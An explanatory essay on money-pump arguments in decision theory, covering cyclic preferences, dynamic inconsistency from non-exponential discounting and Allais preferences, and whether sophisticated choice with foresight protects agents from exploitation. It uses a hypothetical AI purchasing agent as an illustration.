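# Exploitation by a sequence of offers, and whether planning protects AI agents

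## How a series of acceptable offers can end in a certain loss

A money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole sequence in advance. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices fit its beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines an agent as anything "capable of deliberation and action", usually a person. Philosophers and economists use money pumps mainly to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational.

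*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with the best-known case, in which a dean in 1955 has three contracts to offer. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate already has the offer of A but prefers C, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the lower rank. The candidate also prefers B to C, because B carries more prestige for only $500 less, and prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean offers C in exchange for A and a $20 bribe, then B for C and another $20, then A for B and another $20. The candidate accepts every time and ends up with contract A again and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer C again.

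The story goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), in which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes credit Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, with the inspiration. A department head charges a "Mr. S." $25 to move from the assistant to the associate post, and another $25 to move up to the full professorship. The story ends as the head offers him the assistant post again. By then Mr. S. has spent $50 to move from the assistant post to the full professorship, although he prefers the assistant post. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes used the story to support a slightly different point, that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally. On their account, a choice is rational only if the chooser prefers nothing else on offer, and whichever post Mr. S. takes, he would rather have another. The name "money pump" came ten years later, and Gustafsson traces it to the psychologists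 Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

### Preferences and the four axioms

Each swap is an improvement in the candidate's own judgment, so if something has gone wrong, it lies in how the preferences fit together. A preference here is a lasting disposition to rank one option above another, and Davidson and colleagues treat particular choices only as evidence of it. If Mr. S. had changed his mind about A and C halfway through, his choices would not show that his preferences were ever circular.

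Agents also have preferences between risky options. Decision theorists therefore speak of prospects: a prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, where a final outcome describes everything the agent cares about. A signed contract is a prospect with one possible outcome, and a lottery ticket is a prospect with several. According to expected utility theory, there is a way to assign each outcome o a number u(o), its utility, such that the agent's preferences follow the probability-weighted sum

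EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

where p(o) is the probability of o in prospect X. The agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) is at least as large as EU(Y). For prospects with finitely many outcomes, four axioms guarantee that such numbers exist:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
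- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and some third prospect Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

Ordinary people violate all of them, and Gustafsson gives an everyday example of each. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and is not indifferent between them either, violates completeness. A coffee drinker violates transitivity if he cannot taste one extra lump of sugar and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same, yet prefers three lumps to one. Someone violates independence if they prefer a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair offers a two-thirds chance of getting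 each option in the first pair, and nothing otherwise, so independence requires the same preference in both. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second.

Gustafsson argues that money pumps show violations of the first three axioms to be irrational. For continuity he finds only a close variant of a money pump, in which the exploiter collects a fixed payment but runs an arbitrarily small risk of having to give something valuable in return. The dean's candidate violates transitivity with a full cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

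### What counts as a money pump

The dean took three bribes, but a single payment is enough to produce a certain loss. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) make the first two swaps free and charge only for the last. The notation A− means contract A minus $20. A− is a souring of A, meaning a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. That respect need not be money. It could be an hour of wasted time, if the agent minds wasting time.

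Gustafsson thinks the candidate can't escape simply by never paying for anything. If you strictly prefer A to B, there should be some price, perhaps a very small one, at which you would still rather have A. Suppose $20 is low enough that the candidate prefers A− to B. Suppose too that the candidate, who prefers C to A, also prefers C to A−.

Decision theorists draw such a case as a decision tree, a diagram of the choices an agent will face, the events it will learn of, and the outcomes they lead to. This case has no chance events, and the offers stop once the agent refuses one, so a small table can replace the diagram.

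| Offer | Give up | Receive | If the candidate refuses | If the candidate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | keeps A, no more offers | offer 2 follows |
| 2 | C | B | keeps C, no more offers | offer 3 follows |
| 3 | B | A− | keeps B | ends with A− |

A plan specifies what to choose at each point of the tree that the agent may reach while following it. Of the four plans here, refusing at once yields A, accepting one swap yields C, accepting two yields B, and accepting all three yields A−. Accepting all three is a dominated plan, which means that another available plan, in this case refusing at once, gives a better result whatever happens. An agent that knows this tree from the start and still carries out the dominated plan has paid $20 for a contract it could have kept for free.

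Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes the victim as "financially worse off and better off in no respect", which is narrower than having made a string of trades one regrets. A candidate who starts with contract A and ends with C minus $20 has lost money, but may well prefer the result to A and so be better off in some respect. Missing out on a gain doesn't meet the definition either. Gustafsson imagines an endless series of offers, each adding a little money, in which anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay extra. Wherever an agent stops, it could have had more by stopping later, so even an agent with faultless preferences has to forgo some money, though it doesn't have to hand any over.

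Some ruinous sequences also fall outside the definition because the victim gets something in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears an electric device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the self-torturer may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but can never permanently go back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so every step looks worth taking, but the top settings are agony and the self-torturer would much rather have stayed at 0. At setting 1,000, the self-torturer is worse off by their own standards but has $10 million, so the result is not a souring of the starting point.

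Informal versions often leave out the requirement that the agent know the sequence in advance. In the same encyclopedia entry, Alex, who has cyclic preferences over three types of computer, starts with a type C computer and $100, makes three trades at a dollar each, and ends with a type C computer and $97. But Alex has an excuse, because the third offer was a surprise. The dean's candidate has the same excuse, having heard of each swap only when the dean proposed it. Both examples are money pumps in the strict sense only if the victim knows the full schedule beforehand.

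For the same reason, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz insist that the exploiter have no information the agent lacks. Someone with superior knowledge can take money from almost anybody. A dealer who knows that a painting is a forgery can sell it at full price to a buyer whose preferences satisfy all four axioms, and the buyer loses only because they did not know. A loss through bad luck does not count as exploitation either. Someone who pays $10 for an even chance of $30 and loses is $10 poorer, but the seller was equally likely to lose $20. The disadvantage has to be guaranteed, as Rabinowicz (2008) puts it in *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints*. An agent is therefore exploitable if its preferences and its way of choosing would let someone who knows no more than it does lead it into a certain loss.

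The wording of this condition is disputed. Gustafsson mentions a proposal by the philosopher Rachael Briggs that requires the exploiter to behave as the agent expects, whatever the exploiter knows. The two conditions lead to the same verdict in the case of the dean with a published schedule.

### Myopic and naive choice

Preferences alone do not determine what the candidate will do in the three-offer tree. That also depends on the method of choosing.

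A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last. The candidate compares C with A and accepts the first offer, compares B with C and accepts the second, then compares A− with B and accepts the third. Knowing the schedule makes no difference, because a myopic agent doesn't consider later offers when it chooses.

A naive agent is less crude. It looks over all the plans, picks the one that now seems best and acts on it, without asking whether it will keep to that plan later. But the candidate prefers C to A, B to C, and A to both B and A−, so none of the four results is best. Gustafsson therefore borrows a more permissive rule from the political theorist Thomas Schwartz. It excludes an option only if the agent prefers some available rival both to that option and to everything that option beats. The rule excludes A−, because the candidate prefers A both to A− and to B, the only result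 A− beats. It leaves A, B and C as acceptable aims.

So under this method, the candidate may reasonably plan to get B by accepting the first two swaps and refusing the third. The first two go as planned. At the third offer, the candidate must choose between B and A−, and prefers A− to B. The candidate's preferences have not changed, but contract A, which had counted against A− while it was available, can no longer be reached by any remaining plan. The naive candidate therefore takes the third swap and pays.

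This failure is a little weaker than the myopic one. A myopic agent with cyclic preferences is bound to be exploited, whereas a naive agent's rule permits exploitation but doesn't require it. The candidate could also have followed the rule by aiming for A, refusing the first offer and keeping the money.

Decision theorists have proposed two remedies. An agent using sophisticated choice predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when choosing now. An agent using resolute choice first adopts the best plan, then carries it out even when it would otherwise choose differently.

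### Is the agent irrational, and will it lose money?

The same structure can arise in a goal-directed AI agent, a system that chooses actions over many steps to pursue an objective. Suppose a company uses a purchasing agent to find and keep a good supplier. The agent compares suppliers on price, speed and reliability, and follows the sensible-sounding rule of switching whenever a rival is better on two of the three. From best to worst, the suppliers rank X, Y, Z on price, Y, Z, X on speed, and Z, X, Y on reliability. Then X beats Y on price and reliability, Y beats Z on price and speed, and Z beats X on speed and reliability. If each switch carries a $20 fee, a myopic agent following this rule pays $60 to return to the supplier it started with.

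The philosopher's question of whether such an agent is irrational can have a different answer from the engineer's question of whether it will in fact be led into losses.

It hardly matters to Gustafsson whether anyone like the dean exists. He assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational should not depend on whom one happens to meet. The size of the loss hardly matters to him either, and he says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy quotes David Lewis making a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Lewis remarks that there are not many "sneaky Dutchmen" around and that one can refuse to deal with them. He sees the vulnerability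 as a symptom of the bettor's fault, which is holding two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

Levy doubts that the corresponding diagnosis works for cyclic preferences. In an earlier paper, Gustafsson removed the exploiter and let Mr. S. choose once from all three posts, arguing that he would be dissatisfied whichever he took. Levy replies that someone's preferences between pairs do not determine what they prefer when all three options are available. Mr. S. might pick at random, or the wider choice might change how he sees the options. This seems a fair objection to Gustafsson's single-choice argument, but it does less to help an agent that meets its options in pairs, as the purchasing agent does when suppliers approach it one after another.

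An engineer cares mainly about how likely the loss is and how large it would be. A purchasing agent with circular preferences costs its owner nothing if no supplier ever completes the circle, or if a spending limit stops the agent after the first fee. The engineer also has to count losses left out by the restriction on what the exploiter may know. If a supplier exploits a private fact about next month's prices, that doesn't show the purchasing agent is irrational, but the company still loses the money.

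## Dynamic consistency and how it differs from being exploitable

The dean's candidate loses money even though the candidate's preferences stay the same throughout. Other agents lose money because their preferences change between offers, in a way they could have predicted. An agent is dynamically consistent if its preferences over what to do in a future situation do not change when it reaches that situation. For example, if it prefers on Monday to refuse an offer due on Friday, and the week goes as expected, it still prefers to refuse on Friday.

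The idea comes from economics. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible spending plan today will keep to it later if free to reconsider, even when their income and desires turn out as expected. He concluded that in general they will not, because of the way people discount the future. Suppose you are looking forward to drinking champagne on 26 September. If you give that pleasure a certain weight because the date is your birthday, the weight stays the same as the date approaches, but a weight based on how many months away the date is will change.

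Hammond (1976), in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice*, took the problem beyond spending plans. In his example, as retold in Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, a person is wondering whether to try an addictive drug. The person's first choice is to take the drug while it is harmless and then stop, the second is never to start, and the last is to become an addict. But anyone who starts becomes addicted, and an addict prefers to carry on, so the plan to stop fails. Someone who had foreseen this might never have started. For Hammond, the essential point is that the preference between stopping and carrying on has reversed, whether time or the drug caused the change.

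A preference reversal is a foreseeable change in which of two options an agent prefers, caused either by the passage of time or by learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer is. The definition is limited to these causes because most changes of mind are harmless. If you plan to drive to work and then hear that the road has flooded, you can take the train without any inconsistency, because a complete plan would have included "drive unless the road floods" and you would be following it. Lotito therefore excludes changes of plan that come from new information or from mistakes.

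Unexpected changes of goal are a separate case. Suppose a developer retrains a purchasing agent halfway through a task so that it cares about speed instead of cost, and the agent pays to undo its earlier orders. Its old preferences may have been consistent. A trader could plan to profit from the retraining only by knowing about it when the agent did not, and the definition of exploitability excludes that advantage. An agent that knows the retraining is coming is more like the potential addict. The person in Strotz's theory drops yesterday's plan without learning anything new or having an unexpected change of taste, because they apply the same discount function from a later date.

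### The two-payment example

Such a change can cost an agent money. For example, an agent might halve the value of anything it won't receive immediately, however long the delay. It has a claim to $100 at time 1, and a dealer offers to swap it for a claim to $150 at time 2.

| When the agent compares them | $100 at time 1 | $150 at time 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 50 | 75 | $150 |
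| Time 1 | 100 | 75 | $100 |

At time 0 both payments are in the future, so the agent halves the value of each and prefers the larger one. At time 1 the $100 is immediate and counts in full, while the $150 is still in the future and counts for half.

The dealer charges $10 for each swap. At time 0 the agent pays $10 to exchange the $100 for the $150, because 75 minus 10 is more than 50. At time 1 it pays another $10 to swap back, because 100 minus 10 is more than 75. It ends with $100 less $20 in fees. It would have had the $100 and no fees if it had refused both offers, so it has carried out a dominated plan. The dealer ends with the same claims it started with, plus $20.

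A myopic agent makes these trades because it looks at one swap at a time. A naive agent makes them too, even if the dealer announces both offers in advance. At time 0 it compares three plans. Keeping the $100 is worth 50. Swapping once is worth 65, after the fee. Swapping twice is worth 35, because the agent gets back a payment worth 50, pays $10 now and expects to pay another $10 later, which counts as 5. The naive agent therefore plans to swap once and keep the $150. At time 1, however, it prefers to swap back, so it carries out the plan it had ranked last.

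The dealer could have charged more. The agent values each swap at $25, so it would pay any fee below that each time and could lose almost $50 in total.

### Why exponential discounting produces no reversal

An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a payment by the same factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every period of delay. At time 0, this agent values the $100 at 100γ and the $150 at 150γ². At time 1, it values them at 100 and 150γ. Both time-0 values are γ times the time-1 values, so the agent ranks the two payments the same way at both times.

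With γ = 0.9, the agent values the $100 and the $150 at 90 and 121.5 at time 0, then at 100 and 135 at time 1. It pays $10 for the first swap, refuses the second and ends with $150 less the $10. With γ = 0.5, the values are 50 and 37.5, then 100 and 75, so the agent refuses the first swap and keeps its $100. An exponential discounter can be very impatient without being inconsistent. In Strotz's example, someone dividing their spending between 1957 and 1958 will make the same decision in 1956 as in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years is the same on both dates.

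The converse also holds, provided that the weight depends only on the length of the delay. If d(t) is the weight an agent gives to something t periods away, our agent compares the two payments using d(2) and d(1) at time 0, and d(1) and d(0) at time 1. To rule out a reversal for every pair of amounts, the ratio d(2)/d(1) must equal d(1)/d(0). The same argument applies to each later pair of dates, so every weight must be the same multiple of the one before, which is exponential discounting. In the two-payment example, the ratio is 1 at time 0 and one half at time 1. The agent therefore reverses its preference whenever the later payment is more than the earlier one but less than twice as much, as $150 is.

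People often seem to discount in some other way. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1 + kt), can produce this pattern. With t in days and k = 0.2, the $100 is worth about 14.3 when it is 30 days away, and the $110 about 15.3. Thirty days later, they are worth 100 and about 91.7. The preference reverses because the first day of delay reduces a reward's value by a much larger fraction than the thirty-first does.

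Lattimore and Hutter also studied artificial agents whose discount function may change with age. They proved that such an agent is consistent exactly when the weights it later gives the remaining dates are a constant multiple of its original weights for those dates. Some agents that are not exponential discounters meet this condition. For example, an agent that values all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignores later ones never has a reason to revise its plans. By contrast, an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can have a reason to revise them, because its horizon moves forward with each step.

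Small departures from consistency do limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter proved a bound on how much an agent can lose, by its original standards, when its discount weights shift only slightly from one step to the next. Rounding errors in a program meant to discount exponentially therefore can't lead to disaster.

### The Allais choices as a decision tree

Preferences can also reverse when no payment is delayed. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) lists both non-exponential discounting and preferences that are not linear in probabilities as causes of inconsistency. Expected utility is linear in probabilities because it is a probability-weighted sum. An agent that violates independence does not evaluate risks by expected utility.

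The best-known violation comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who asked people to choose between the first two lotteries below and also between the last two.

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, first pair | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky, first pair | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Safe, second pair | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Risky, second pair | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

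Many people choose the safe lottery in the first pair and the risky one in the second. Within each pair, the two lotteries have the same result in the 89% column, so that column shouldn't affect an expected utility maximiser's choice. Without that column, the two pairs are identical. The first choice implies that 0.11 · u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 · u($5 million) + 0.01 · u($0), and the second implies the opposite.

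The decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned this into a sequence, in an example that Lotito describes. An agent will draw a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent receives nothing. If it is white, the agent may choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. The agent must announce at 8:55 what it will choose if the ball is white, then draws the ball at 9:00 and, if it is white, actually chooses at 9:05.

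At 8:55, planning to take the sure million gives the agent an 11% chance of $1 million. Planning to gamble gives it a 10% chance of $5 million, since 11% times 10/11 is 10%. These are the safe and risky lotteries of the second pair, so an agent with the usual Allais preferences announces that it will gamble. Then it draws a white ball and must choose between a certain million and a gamble that might leave it with nothing. If it dislikes giving up a certain million, as people with these preferences typically do, it takes the million and abandons its plan.

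Learning that the ball is white differs from hearing about the flooded road, because the agent's plan already covered what to do if the ball was white. If the ball had been orange, both plans would have paid nothing. No result of the draw could have given the agent a reason to prefer the gamble, yet it preferred the gamble before the draw.

This can't happen to an expected utility maximiser. At 8:55, the expected utility of each plan is

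0.11 · EU(the option chosen after a white ball) + 0.89 · u($0).

The second term is the same for both plans, and the first multiplies the later value by a fixed number, so the plan that is better at 8:55 must lead to the option that is better at 9:05. Exponential discounting works in much the same way, since moving to an earlier date multiplies all the values by γ without changing their order.

An agent with the Allais preferences that prefers to gamble at 9:05 keeps to its plan in this tree, but would abandon it if an orange ball paid $1 million instead of nothing. In that second tree, planning to take the sure million guarantees $1 million whatever the colour of the ball, while planning to gamble gives the risky lottery of the first pair. The agent therefore plans to take the million, but gambles if it draws a white ball. Whichever option an agent with the Allais preferences strictly prefers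 at 9:05, it will abandon its plan in one of the two trees.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the independence axiom from a requirement that behaviour be consistent across the parts of a decision tree. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates the result with explicit assumptions. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Suppose also that the agent treats a multi-stage lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities, and that at each point it considers only what can still happen. Such an agent is dynamically consistent in every tree if and only if its preferences satisfy independence.

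Those last two assumptions can be challenged. The economist Mark Machina defends agents that violate independence, arguing that they need not ignore risks they have already run. For agents that do ignore those risks, ambiguity aversion (a dislike of betting on unknown probabilities) can produce reversals, as the Allais preferences can.

### Inconsistency without loss

A reversal does not by itself cause a certain loss. Suppose the dealer in the two-payment example makes only the first offer. The agent pays $10 and later receives $150. At time 1 it may wish it still had the $100, but it ends up with $40 more in exchange for waiting. Now suppose the agent starts with the claim to $150 and hears only the second offer. It pays $10 to get $100 sooner instead. It would have disapproved of this trade at time 0, but it does get an earlier payment. The loss is certain only when the agent can trade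 both before and after the reversal, because the second trade then undoes the first and leaves the agent with its original $100, less $20 in fees.

The Allais reversal works the same way. Suppose the agent has a ticket that pays $1 million if the ball is white. Before the draw, a dealer offers to exchange it, for a $10 fee, for a ticket that gives the gamble if the ball is white. If the ball is white, the dealer offers to replace the gamble with the sure million for another $10. A myopic or naive agent accepts both trades if it prefers the million once the ball is drawn and cares little about $10 compared with these prizes. It ends up $20 worse off than if it had kept its first ticket if the ball is white, and $10 worse off if it is orange. The dealer profits either way, without knowing more about the draw than the agent does.

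An agent can also lose reward this way when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 outside a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 in the next period, and the benefits give 30 in the period after that. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once it has bought the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. The two trades are buying the membership and then going home, and together they leave the agent 1 unit of reward worse off than if it had gone home at the start.

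An agent can lose out without paying anybody. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that cares only about the current step and the next. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now or wait one step and collect 2/3, so it waits, intending to collect then. When that step arrives, a slightly larger reward is again one step away, and the agent waits again. It waits forever and gets nothing. The receding reward has the same effect as a dealer who keeps returning with a new offer. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead and that this seldom seems to cause them serious problems, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

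Dynamic inconsistency is therefore distinct from exploitability. It is a feature of an agent's preferences over time, and whether those preferences expose the agent to a sure loss also depends on how it chooses and which trades it might face. Strotz saw nothing obviously irrational in a person who is in conflict with their future self, so long as they take the conflict into account. Some agents with changing tastes behave as though their tastes were fixed. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same plan for spending on a single good, and the agent never revises it. They suggest that this can make the agent less vulnerable to Dutch books.

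### Loss without a change of preference

The dean's candidate is the opposite case, dynamically consistent but exploitable. Gustafsson holds the candidate's preferences fixed throughout the decision tree. At the start, the candidate would already choose to take A− over keeping B at the third offer, and does so when that offer comes. The candidate still loses $20 because the preferences form a cycle.

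A naive candidate can set out to get contract B and end up with A−, which some definitions would count as inconsistency. Etchart-Vincent points out that an agent's original plan exists only in its head, and proposes to detect inconsistency by comparing what the agent does step by step with what it would do if it had to commit to every choice at the outset. A naive candidate who would commit to B but ends up with A− fails this test. But it fails only because contract A is no longer available, and it ranked A− above B all along. In the two-payment example the agent's ranking itself changes, since at time 0 it would have said that it wanted to keep the $150.

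The difference affects how much an exploiter can take. Once the two-payment agent has swapped back and received its $100, the dealer needs a new pair of payments to exploit it again, because the agent will never again prefer the old $150. The dean, however, can offer contract C again as soon as the candidate has bought back A, and a myopic candidate will keep paying until the money runs out or the preferences change.

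## Looking ahead: what sophisticated choice prevents and what it costs

A candidate who knows the dean's schedule in advance can avoid the loss by using backward induction, which solves a decision tree from its last choices to its first and is the usual way of making sophisticated choice precise. If the candidate accepted the second offer, they would hold contract B at the third and swap it for A−, which they prefer to B. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it means keeping C. The candidate prefers C to A−, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, while refusing it leaves them with A. Since they prefer C to A, they accept the first swap, which is free, and stop there.

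The candidate would also escape if A− were better than C. Accepting the first swap would then lead through the second and third to A−, so the candidate would refuse and keep A. Rabinowicz (2000) gives the general reason in *Money Pump with Foresight*. When a refusal ends the offers, a sophisticated agent can always keep what it has by refusing the first one. It correctly predicts where accepting would lead, so it accepts only if it prefers that result to what it has.

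By the 1990s many philosophers thought that foresight protected agents from money pumps. Frederic Schick had written in 1986 that someone who sees "which way the wind is blowing" would stop trading. Edward McClennen, the main advocate of resolute choice, agreed that sophisticated choice stops the pump, and so did Rabinowicz in 1995. But in the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works on agents with foresight.

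### An exploiter who repeats refused offers

Rabinowicz's exploiter repeats any offer that is refused. Suppose the dean does the same, and will meet the candidate exactly three times. The swaps are the same as before, and the result depends only on how many the candidate accepts. Accepting none leaves A, one gives C, two give B, and three give A−.

At the last meeting, the candidate will accept whatever the dean offers, because each swap is an improvement and no more offers follow. At the second meeting, a candidate who has already swapped once will accept, because accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. A candidate who has not yet swapped will also accept, because accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C. At the first meeting, accepting therefore leads to A− and refusing leads to B. The candidate prefers A−, and so makes all three swaps and pays $20 to get back contract A.

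Refusing now reduces the total number of swaps by only one instead of stopping the pump, which leaves the candidate one step further back in the cycle, with a contract they like less. Rabinowicz proved that this happens with cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the fees never become large enough to reverse a preference.

This result depends on what the candidate expects to do after a mistake. Backward induction assumes that the candidate would choose rationally later, even after irrationally accepting or refusing the first offer. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected to this assumption in 1987. Someone who has just acted irrationally has some reason to expect to do so again.

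Gustafsson shows how the doubt can stop the pump. Suppose the candidate predicts that, after accepting the first offer, they would foolishly refuse the next two and finish with C. Refusing the first offer would still lead to B. Since B is better than C, accepting would be a mistake, and the foolish refusals would happen only after that mistake. These predictions are consistent, and a candidate who believes them gets B without paying. To rule them out, we would have to require rational agents to keep trusting themselves even after acting irrationally.

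### The pump that starts with the payment

The objection does not apply to a tree where every move that backward induction selects ends the sequence. Rabinowicz calls such trees BI-terminating. In 2001 he described one in which an agent with cyclic preferences passes up a free benefit, but he still believed that the agent would not pay in any such tree. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later found one in which it does. Their tree reverses the order of the dean's offers, which now end when the agent accepts one.

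| Offer | Give up | Receive | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− | ends with A− | offer 2 follows |
| 2 | A | B | ends with B | offer 3 follows |
| 3 | A | C | ends with C | keeps A |

The candidate pays $20 at the first offer, for nothing except an end to the offers, because of what they would choose later. At the third offer, they would take C, which they prefer to A. At the second offer, accepting gives B and refusing leads to C, so they would take B. At the first offer, accepting gives A− and refusing leads to B. The candidate prefers A− to B, so they pay. Refusing all three offers would have left them with contract A and the $20.

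The same scheme could work on the purchasing agent with circular preferences over suppliers. The agent would pay its current supplier $20 to close the tender, because otherwise it would switch to a supplier it likes less.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can defend this result without assuming anything about what the candidate does after a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then a candidate who reaches the second offer has made no mistake and has no reason for self-doubt. If refusing the second offer were also rational, the candidate would choose rationally at the third offer and take C. But then refusing the second offer would be irrational, because the candidate could have had B instead of C. So the candidate would take B at the second offer. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational after all, because it leads to B when the candidate could have had A−. Accepting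 the first offer makes sense for a candidate who expects to take B otherwise.

The price can be large. Suppose that, for any two neighbouring contracts in the cycle, the candidate would pay one cent more for the one they prefer, however much both cost. The dean can then draw up a very long list of offers that cycles through A, B and C, with the price falling by one cent each time. The list opens with A for $1,000,000.02 and ends with A for three cents, B for two cents and C for one cent. The candidate prefers each offer to the one after it, so they take the first.

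Other philosophers had tried to do without backward induction altogether. In Dougherty's "deluxe" pump, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C and trades single units around the cycle, so that each swap looks good whatever the agent does about the other swaps. The goods must come in units, and the agent's desire for another unit must not depend on how many it has. John Cantwell designed a pump in which the agent always pays for something it could have had for free, though perhaps not for what it had at the start. An agent that begins with A might finish with a soured C, which it prefers to A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this counts as exploitation, since the agent may be better off and the exploiter may make no profit.

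Some defenders of cyclic preferences say the candidate never had the option of keeping A, because the candidate could not make their later self refuse B and C. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable for someone with these preferences. But he objects to the preferences themselves, which are why the candidate cannot count on keeping A.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposes a rule of self-regulation. Roughly, an agent should avoid, if it can, any step that might lead to a result it would not have chosen from everything available at the start. A candidate who follows this rule refuses to pay for A−. Gustafsson replies that the argument by contradiction still applies, and gives a pump that the rule does not stop. The candidate holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-three chance of each contract. The dean first offers to take $20 and leave the ticket as it is. If the candidate refuses, the dean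 will wait for the draw and then offer to swap the contract drawn for the one the candidate prefers to it, for $40. If the candidate would pay $40 for each of these swaps, refusing leads to the same one-in-three chances, less $40, so it is better to pay the $20. Both results are worse than the original ticket, so self-regulation rules out neither.

Rabinowicz accepts that agents with foresight can be exploited but denies that this alone makes them irrational. He compares them with someone who expects a brainwashing. Suppose you think there is a one-in-five chance that tomorrow someone will brainwash you into giving a claim a probability of only 50%. You now think the claim is 75% likely to be true even if that happens. A bookmaker sells you two bets today. One costs $1 and pays $5 if the brainwashing happens. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if there is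 no brainwashing. Both prices are fair given your current probabilities. If the brainwashing happens, the bookmaker buys back the second bet tomorrow for $10, which by then seems fair to you. You lose $1 whether or not you are brainwashed.

Foresight does not protect you from a persistent bookmaker. Whether or not you bet today, he will offer you $10 after the brainwashing in return for a promise to pay $20 if the claim is true, and you know that you will accept. If he adds a small bonus to each bet, taking today's bets as well can only improve your position. Yet you may have very good reason to expect the brainwashing, so Rabinowicz concludes that being exploitable does not prove you are irrational. He admits that the comparison with cyclic preferences is limited, because an agent with such preferences doesn't expect its judgment to get worse.

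### Paying to avoid a free choice

Sophisticated agents whose preferences reverse are exploitable in a similar way. Suppose an agent with the Allais preferences faces Raiffa's urn, holding a ticket that gives the $5 million gamble if the ball is white and nothing if it is orange. The agent knows that if the ball is white, it can swap the gamble for a sure $1 million at no charge. Before the draw it prefers to keep the gamble, but it knows it will prefer the million once a white ball appears. It therefore pays $10 before the draw to remove the swap option, although it could have kept the gamble for free by refusing the swap.

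This works if the agent would choose the million after a white ball. If it would gamble instead, the same scheme works in the version where an orange ball pays $1 million. The agent then starts with a guaranteed million and pays to avoid a later chance to gamble. Gustafsson uses a decision tree with this structure against agents that violate independence.

### Ambiguity aversion

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, extend the argument to agents that care how clear their evidence is. Let H be a claim about which the agent has relatively clear evidence, such as that a fair coin will land heads. Let U be a claim about which its evidence is more ambiguous, such as that a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls will be red. Elga and Gustafsson describe an agent as ambiguity-averse if, for some pair of outcomes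 such as $100 and nothing,

1. it prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and
2. it prefers a bet against H to a bet against U.

An expected utility maximiser with ordinary probabilities cannot have both preferences, because the first requires H to be more likely than U and the second requires H to be less likely. An ambiguity-seeking agent has the same pattern of preferences, with the more ambiguous claim in the role of H, so the same proof applies to it.

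Daniel Ellsberg, who made such urns famous in 1961, sympathised with people who prefer the clearer bet and denied that they were "throwing away utility". Elga and Gustafsson try to show that these people do throw away utility. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so after it learns something. They also assume that the agent values outcomes the same way throughout and knows all this about itself.

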